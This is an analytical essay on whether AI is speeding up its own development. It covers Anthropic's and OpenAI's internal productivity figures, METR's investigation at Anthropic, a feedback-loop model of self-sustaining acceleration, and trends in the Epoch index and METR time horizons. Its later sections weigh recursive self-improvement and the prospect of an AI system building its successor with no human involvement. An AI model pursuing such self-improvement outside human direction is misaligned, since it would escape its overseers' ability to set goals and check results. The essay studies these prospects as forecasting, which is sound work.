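People at AI companies still choose the goals and judge the results, but AI does a growing share of the work in between. AI can speed up its own progress only if it makes research more productive and the extra research improves the next model enough to repeat the gain. Companies publish many figures on how much work their models do, but few on how much faster the models improve as a result.

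### Code that Claude writes and research that it leads

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which compiled them itself. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's production codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude, and other programs automatically generate some of the rest. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

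The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years of little change. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of that code, the other 20 per cent was still 1.6 times the 2024 total per engineer. Engineers are probably not typing more than before, so either other automatically generated code has increased too or Claude writes more than Anthropic can trace.

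Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But the company saved that labour only if it would otherwise have assigned someone to fix those errors.

In its own post on the measurement, Anthropic reported that Claude led under 1 per cent of the company's AI R&D work in February and 26 per cent in August, counting research as well as code. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

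The share of work that Claude leads has risen strikingly, but it doesn't measure how much faster research gets done. Suppose that work used to take 26 per cent of researchers' time and now takes none. The same people could then do 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times as much. Time spent supervising Claude would lower that figure, and Claude's help with the other 74 per cent would raise it. The share also can't keep growing at this pace, since less than another fourfold increase would bring it to 100 per cent.

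In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about how much AI increased their output on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

Anthropic's estimates for the company as a whole were much lower. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its public position in August was that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi). Anthropic still did not claim a sustained doubling attributable to AI.

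A fourfold gain for individuals can mean a much smaller gain for the company. Anthropic says that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become a bottleneck. Its staff also have far more ideas and new tools than the company can pursue. As with the kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up, overall speed increasingly depends on the work that hasn't become faster.

### OpenAI's research intern

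OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, as Clark noted earlier that year in *Automating AI Research*. On 6 September, the company announced in a post called *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities.

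Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. An AI intern of this kind can save a great deal of time, but it can't carry out the whole process of AI development without people. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards that goal.

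OpenAI also said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The increase suggests that OpenAI finds the models at least somewhat useful. But the company didn't publish the share itself, which could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent.

### More output and better research

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, has given the clearest warning against treating such figures as progress. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that the AI models of early 2025 slowed them down by 19 per cent. Yet afterwards the developers believed that AI had cut their working time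 by about 20 per cent.

The slowdown is weak evidence about the models of 2026, which can work alone for much longer. The developers' mistake about their own speed is more relevant, because most later figures rely on the same kind of self-assessment. In a METR survey from May 2026, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues cite this survey and Anthropic's fourfold figure, and consider the upward trend clear but the size of the gain hard to interpret.

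In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for relying on a staff survey, which it said provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers. It also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

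In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Repeating one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but the original authors knew the questions well and had no obvious reason to flatter the agents. Using AI to run ten times as many experiments would hardly increase progress if most of them led nowhere.

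Anthropic has evidence that its models are getting better at choosing what to do next. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate model that could see how the session ended judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a model from November 2025. The gain between models is more informative than the 64 per cent, because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor, which favours the models. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time.

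Agents also seem to run out of good ideas sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that a community of programmers competes to train quickly. People had spent roughly $2,500 in labour on each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents' first gains cost much less, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The result comes from a single run on a small model that people had already improved many times, but it suggests that spending ten times as much on agents may bring far less than ten times the progress.

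### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough estimate of whether all this help is enough. They multiply three responses:

loop strength = returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

If the product is above 1, progress can accelerate even with a fixed number of people and chips. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.

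The estimate of the returns to research compares how fast algorithms improved with how fast research effort grew, and puts both at a factor of three a year. Staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort gives ln 3/ln 3 = 1, so doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency.

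Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by some factor adds about 6.5 times the natural logarithm of that factor to a model's score on the index, so a doubling adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × 0.693). The 6.5 comes from Epoch's data on how scores relate to the computation used in training. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to algorithmic efficiency by assuming that better algorithms help as much as more computation.

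The remaining number is x, the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the index. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.154.

For each doubling of algorithmic efficiency to lead to another, each point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Doubling efficiency raises the index by 4.5 points. At 15 per cent a point, compounded, this doubles research effort, which is just enough to double efficiency again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

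The best available figures imply less. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't established that AI made engineers any faster. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, then

x = ln 4/16 = 1.386/16 = 0.087,

or about 9 per cent per point. The loop strength is 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. To reach 1, the gain over those 16 points would have had to be almost twelvefold.

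The inputs don't match exactly, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. In a later note for METR, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill describe the calibration as "very loose" and as a first draft.

A loop strength of 0.56 is too weak to sustain acceleration, but it can still more than double the long-run pace of progress, provided the number of people and chips keeps growing as before. If they stopped growing, progress would slow down. Suppose a company doubles its research effort by hiring people and buying chips, and efficiency doubles in response. The better AI raises research effort by another 0.56 of a doubling, which leads to a further 0.32, then 0.18, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 doublings.

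### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The table changes one assumption at a time. Percentages are continuously compounded.

| Assumption | Rise in effort needed per point | Implied rise per point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 42% | 9% | 0.21 |
| Research effort doubles each year | 10% | 9% | 0.89 |
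| Capability response is 5 | 20% | 9% | 0.43 |
| AI has doubled research productivity | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold gain applies only to people's work, a third of research | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |

The pace of algorithmic progress matters most. The threefold figure covers only the initial training of a language model. One estimate for everything that goes into a finished model is tenfold a year, which would put the loop past the threshold. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for small models is only 1.5-fold, which would leave the loop at about a fifth of the necessary strength. Progress is probably faster than that for a company's large models, but part of it may depend on training runs that keep getting bigger.

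The fourfold gain is the weakest input, and most corrections lower it. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed as much as the developers in METR's trial did, the true gain is about 2.7-fold and the loop strength falls to 0.4. People's work is also only part of research. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model, and most of the rest goes on computing. If AI makes people four times as productive but the supply of chips for experiments stays the same, total research effort rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The loop would then have to be five times as strong to sustain acceleration.

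Errors in different inputs can also cancel out. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and AI has only doubled research productivity, the loop strength is 0.59, almost the same as in the original calculation. So the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a self-sustaining loop, but it supports a strength below 1 more than one above 1.

### Why the response may be rising

Averaging over 16 points hides any change in the response to each point, which Cunningham and colleagues think is growing. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was much use to researchers. If the first eight points made researchers only 20 per cent more productive and the last eight raised their productivity to four times its original level, the recent response would be ln(4/1.2)/8, or 15 per cent per point, which is almost exactly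 the threshold.

There are good reasons to expect such a pattern. An AI system that can only complete lines of code saves time on typing, while one that can write a program, run it and fix its own mistakes saves time on the whole task, so further improvements apply to a larger share of the work. The effect could eventually reverse because, by Amdahl's law, the remaining human work would increasingly limit the overall speed.

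Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the response from what companies spend. They treat each point on the index as equivalent to having roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers of the same quality. Those workers' share of the budget indicates how much they add to research, because a company that spends sensibly will spend more on whatever contributes more. If running AI takes 10 per cent of research spending, each point raises research effort by 1.5 to 3 per cent.

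On the higher estimate, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI before the loop could sustain itself, and on the lower one, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. Both estimates are rough because they draw on a study from 2023, before coding agents existed. Outsiders could track this share of the budget if companies published what they spend on running AI for research. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that its share has been rising very fast.

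The same increase complicates the original calculation. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year because companies run so many agents, and algorithms are not improving correspondingly faster, the returns to research are below 1. Suppose running AI makes up 5 per cent of research spending and grows 100-fold every six months, while everything else still triples each year. Research effort would then grow about 4.5-fold a year, and if algorithms still improved threefold, the returns to research would be about 0.73. We can't tell whether the agents indicate a stronger loop or falling returns without knowing how fast algorithms improved in the same months.

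### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The first detailed outside estimate of that pace appeared on 5 November 2026. Researchers from METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing staff and examining data on computing, headcount and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible.

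The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure was higher than in Anthropic's earlier system cards partly because METR could include unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

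Faster progress alone would not show that AI caused it. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he thought AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. He suggested that Mythos might instead reflect an unusually large increase in training computation. Based on its data, METR is confident that training computation did not start growing faster. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but calls that number very uncertain and says other causes probably contributed in late 2025.

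Staff told METR that research still advanced mainly through people working with AI, and only to a small extent through AI working alone. In informal polls in October, staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Taken literally, the answers imply a doubling of research effort, which would pass the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model scored less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5. But the gain was twelvefold for individuals and twofold for the company, which is a good reason not to take the answers literally.

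Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that these removals make the work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to say by how much.

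METR also had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and it called a factor above two plausible. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore true as a central estimate but easy to misread.

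### What a doubled pace implies about the loop

A feedback loop about half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires would roughly double the pace. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, feedback multiplies the long-run growth of the index by 1/(1 − loop strength) if outside inputs keep growing at their old rates. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, and the loop strength is 1 − 1/1.8, or 0.44. With the same 80 per cent share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to a strength between about 0.2 and 0.6.

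This is close to the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply, but the agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the formula assumes a loop of constant strength that has had time to settle. If the strength has been rising quickly, one year's pace is a poor guide to its current value. One year of data also can't distinguish a rising growth rate from a single jump to a higher one.

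For the model to hold, algorithms must also have improved implausibly fast. With training computation growing about 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold, the index gains about 17 points a year, 10 from computation and 7 from algorithms. Doubling that gain without faster growth in computation would take 24 points from algorithms, which means a fortyfold improvement in a year. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* considers how automated researchers might raise the fourfold yearly gain that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described. It discusses a rise to 4.8-fold or 8-fold, and treats a fortyfold gain as extreme and unlikely.

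So either algorithms improved faster than many people would have thought plausible, or the index overstates the change. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Cunningham and colleagues expect such narrow abilities to accelerate before broader ones. If so, a company could double its rate of progress on the index while its models improved much less at choosing research directions.

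Even with these doubts, the finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent, and superforecasters 8 per cent, that the growth of effective computation (training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. If the index is accurate, Anthropic was a good part of the way to that tripling within about a year.

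### The case for and against a takeoff

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and called on companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. METR's findings support his claim about recursive self-improvement in the case of Anthropic, if the term means only that AI helps to make better AI. A feedback loop of any strength above zero fits that definition, so his statement doesn't conflict with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate.

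Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. He doesn't expect this in 2026, though he thinks a smaller model might train its successor within a year or two. His main argument is that AI research is mostly routine engineering, in which researchers make a system larger, find out what breaks, fix it and try again. Radical ideas such as the Transformer come years apart, so AI could advance the field without producing any, though more slowly than if it did.

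Clark supports this with results from many tests. On a test of reproducing published research from its code and data, the best score rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. In another test, AI systems train a small language model further for particular tasks. In April 2026 the best systems scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions that human experts had trained. Clark acknowledges that each test has flaws and relies on the overall trend. He also admits that the evidence of creativity is weak. When mathematicians tried a Gemini model on about 700 open problems, it produced 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting.

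This is a good case that AI will take over most engineering, but it doesn't show whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards. If Kirgis and colleagues' results are typical, judgement about what is worth doing remains scarce, and it could limit progress even if it takes up little of a researcher's day. In *When AI builds itself*, Clark and his Anthropic colleague Marina Favaro answer that even if Claude never develops good judgement, each person can spend more time setting directions and can steer far more work than before. They say that a conservative reading of this evidence "still implies compounding acceleration", but that goes too far. Research can speed up a great deal when people spend all their time on directions, but after that, further improvements in execution would save them little time. Acceleration would continue only if AI also made their choices faster or better.

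Ramez Naam used Intel's history to argue against an intelligence explosion in 2010. His September 2026 piece, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, argues that the feedback loop is several times too weak to sustain acceleration and that OpenAI's models have made no clear progress on real research tasks. His conclusion about the loop is easy to reproduce with Cunningham and colleagues' model. If AI has only doubled research productivity, the loop would have to be about 3.6 times as strong as it is to sustain acceleration. If AI has instead produced a fourfold gain, but only on people's share of the work, the loop would have to be more than five times as strong.

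METR's later assessment tests that claim, though not decisively. A loop at a quarter of the necessary strength would raise the long-run pace by only a third. This fits the estimate that includes every developer's models, in which the overall speed-up is 1.4 times and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the gain, or a speed-up of 1.32 times. It doesn't fit the estimate of 1.9 times for Anthropic alone, which implies a loop about twice as strong as Naam's case suggests. The two disagree partly because they count different models, and Naam could not have counted models that Anthropic had not released.

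Nobody has yet shown that the loop has passed the threshold or found good evidence that it will stay below it. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would halt progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation. Cunningham and Whitfill also say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much a better model speeds up the search for better algorithms. A company could measure this by giving randomly chosen research teams a newer model while others kept the old one, and comparing how much each group improved the next system.

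## The measured trend in AI capability

Outsiders can't run an experiment like that, so they mostly judge the pace of AI by test scores. Two series cover several years and many companies' models: Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Both have risen faster since about 2024 than before. It is harder to say whether they are still speeding up, partly because of the choice of units.

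### What survives a change of scale

As with chess ratings, the same progress in AI can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal steps, the way each degree on a thermometer means the same amount of extra heat. Going from 80 to 90 per cent on a test may take a small improvement or a huge one. Without equal steps, he says, we can't tell whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down.

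Switching between a quantity and its logarithm doesn't affect whether growth is singular, but switching to other measures can. For example, a system that makes a mistake every 10 hours on average completes about 90 per cent of one-hour tasks, and one that makes a mistake every 100 hours completes about 99 per cent. If the time between mistakes became infinite, the success rate would reach 100 per cent, which is possible. In his Forethought paper, Ord suggests that METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between mistakes. A system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task METR tests at any length, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

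A sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of scale than gradual acceleration does. If progress doubles in speed on a particular day, it does so on every smooth scale, because changing the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after that day by the same factor. Gradual acceleration can disappear when the scale changes, as when an exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Test scores are therefore better evidence of a jump to a faster pace than of a slow, continuing acceleration.

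Some people call AI progress linear because capability follows the logarithm of resources, and resources grow exponentially. The Capabilities Index fits this description. On the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, the current growth in training computation adds about 10 points a year. If computation grew only as fast as transistor density did under Moore's law, it would add about 2.3 points a year. On this view, AI progress would slow a great deal when spending levelled off, but it wouldn't stop.

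The argument is sound for the index, but the time horizon has grown exponentially from the same resources. Both descriptions imply that progress slows if resources grow more slowly, which is what matters for forecasting. Neither covers the case where AI does part of the research. AI then supplies some of the resources itself, and an outside budget no longer determines how fast they grow.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

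AI models soon reach top scores on most tests, so no single test can track progress for long. Epoch's index therefore combines many tests, using a method from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability score and each test a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the results. This puts models that never took the same test on one scale, as long as other models' results connect the tests they took. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index is logarithmic, like Elo ratings, so on any one test each extra point multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor.

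The table compares four OpenAI models on both series. The rates are simple averages between consecutive rows, with a work week counted as 40 hours.

| Model | Released | Epoch index | Points gained per year | METR horizon | Horizon doubled every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – | 3.5 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9.5 | 39 minutes | 6.0 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11.5 | 214 minutes | 3.3 months |
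| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 | about a work week | 3.7 months |

The index seems to speed up throughout, but each of these rates depends on only two models. If GPT-5 had scored two points higher relative to the others, the last two rates would both have been about 14. Epoch's estimates use many more models. Its analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, found that the best score had grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. With data up to September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the nine additional months of results gave no sign of a further rise in the rate.

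This appears to conflict with METR's finding that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The two figures measure different things, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past and included models that the company hadn't released. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after. That reading doesn't hold for Anthropic once its unreleased models are included. Other companies may have stronger unreleased models too, in which case the public record lags behind the frontier.

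### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the first version combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a software developer a few seconds to research problems that can take an expert eight hours. METR had AI models attempt the tasks, fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's success rates, and used it to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

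*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) extrapolated the trend since 2019, using a doubling time of 218 days, or about seven months. It projected that models would reach a horizon of one work month after eight doublings, about 4.8 years after o1. In January 2026, METR revised its tasks and published new estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The doubling time was 196 days for the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At 89 days, eight doublings would take just under two years.

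Super-exponential growth would produce doubling times that shrink as the starting date gets later. A single jump in the growth rate in 2024 would too, because a series that starts earlier includes more of the slow years.

Two months later METR corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent reduction equals about a month of progress at the 89-day doubling time. If only the newest models lost the full 20 per cent, the doubling time since 2024 would lengthen to roughly 93 days.

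A bigger problem was that METR was running out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. This interval covers almost four doublings, or eleven months of progress at the 89-day pace. Lee concluded in April that nobody knew whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Claude Mythos Preview set the next record, at roughly 16 hours according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had.

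On 20 November METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This is a little slower than doubling every 89 days, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because METR has changed the tasks and had to estimate how long people would need for the longest ones. Still, they don't support the idea that doubling times kept falling in 2026. So far, the horizon is best described as one exponential until about 2024 and a steeper one since.

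The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with time. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so the horizon probably exaggerates their progress in those years. That would make the faster growth since then more impressive.

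Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are scored automatically, rarely punish mistakes and involve no other people or AI agents, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He concludes that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That conclusion is too strong if applied to the trend, because a test that always overstates the length of tasks AI can do by the same factor still gives the right doubling time. The trend would be misleading if models were improving faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones, and there is some evidence that they are.

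### What caused the speed-up

Companies used far more computing power each year, but this explains why AI capability grew better than it explains why the pace changed. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated that the computation OpenAI used for training and experiments grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025.

They also estimated how much computation a longer horizon takes. In their model, the horizon depends on training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in the same family share the same algorithms. The horizon grew by about 0.45 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in computation, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much computation. Combined with the seven-month doubling time, this implies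 that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a wide interval of roughly 2 to 37.

By the same arithmetic, algorithms would have to improve almost 40-fold a year for horizons to double every 3.6 months. That is about the same implausible figure that Anthropic's doubled pace seemed to require. The way computation turns into longer horizons has probably changed.

Reinforcement learning is a plausible explanation for the faster pace. Companies began using it on a large scale to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It works best on tasks whose results a computer can check, as most of METR's are. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, suggests that the faster pace is temporary. If reinforcement learning starts at 1 per cent of a training budget, a company can increase it 100-fold without raising the total budget.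 After that, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

The essay predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but that had not happened by November. The dates also don't fit perfectly, because OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out eight months after the break in Epoch's index. But a break in noisy data is hard to date that precisely.

AI's help with research is unlikely to have caused the change in 2024, since even in early 2025 the experienced developers in METR's trial worked more slowly with AI than without it. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed most of the later speed-up at Anthropic to AI because it concluded that a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. There may well have been two speed-ups, the first mainly from new training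 methods and the second partly from feedback.

### What would reveal a feedback loop

A steeper curve doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up its own development. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, AI does no research, yet the horizon would double twice as fast if a company doubled the growth rate of its computing power. The line can also stay straight despite a feedback loop, if AI takes over more of the research as growth in computing slows.

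A better test, based on Cunningham and colleagues' definition of self-sustaining acceleration, is whether the growth rate rises while people, chips and other outside inputs stay the same. No AI company will stop buying chips to run this test, but limited money, power or chip supply might slow those purchases. Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts what would then happen if AI were adding nothing.

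They assume that progress in algorithms depends on the computing power available for experiments, and that ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's research equation. Algorithmic efficiency then settles into growing λ/β times as fast as computation, and

growth rate of horizon = 0.45 × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of computation.

If λ/β stays constant, halving the growth rate of computation halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months. If the model also includes human researchers, whose number grows as before, the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

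Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's spending plans, in which computation grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Models would reach a horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If they have to succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of half, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. The delays also grow if larger models bring smaller gains, as the results for the largest Llama and Qwen models weakly suggest.

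These dates are already outdated. If Astra's horizon is a work week and the current pace continues, models will reach a month in the spring of 2027, before the slowdown begins. The proportional rule is more useful. If growth in computation halves after 2028 and the horizon's growth halves too, AI is probably contributing little beyond what comes from more computation. If the horizon instead keeps its pace or speeds up, that would be strong evidence that AI's own research is making up the difference. The model can't predict which will happen, because it excludes a software explosion by assumption.

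### How forecasters read the same record

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, relies heavily on the time horizon. Witkin quotes the group as calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put its doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts at about the same time and got very different results. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Part of the difference comes from the survey's demanding definition, which requires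 AGI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Disagreement about the slope can't account for the rest. A horizon of one work week must double 5.6 times to reach a work year of 2,000 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there in the spring of 2028, and even at the old seven-month pace, around the end of 2029. Someone who accepts either trend and still expects AGI around 2050 must think that models with a year-long horizon on METR's tasks would still fall well short of AGI. The two camps disagree about whether success on long tasks with checkable answers carries over to work that needs judgement.

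METR's November update included some tests of this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds data from inside OpenAI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that its models could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Four months is short, and staff may hand over harder work as models improve, which would slow the measured growth. Still, both results suggest that abilities carry over more slowly than the AI Futures Project's approach requires.

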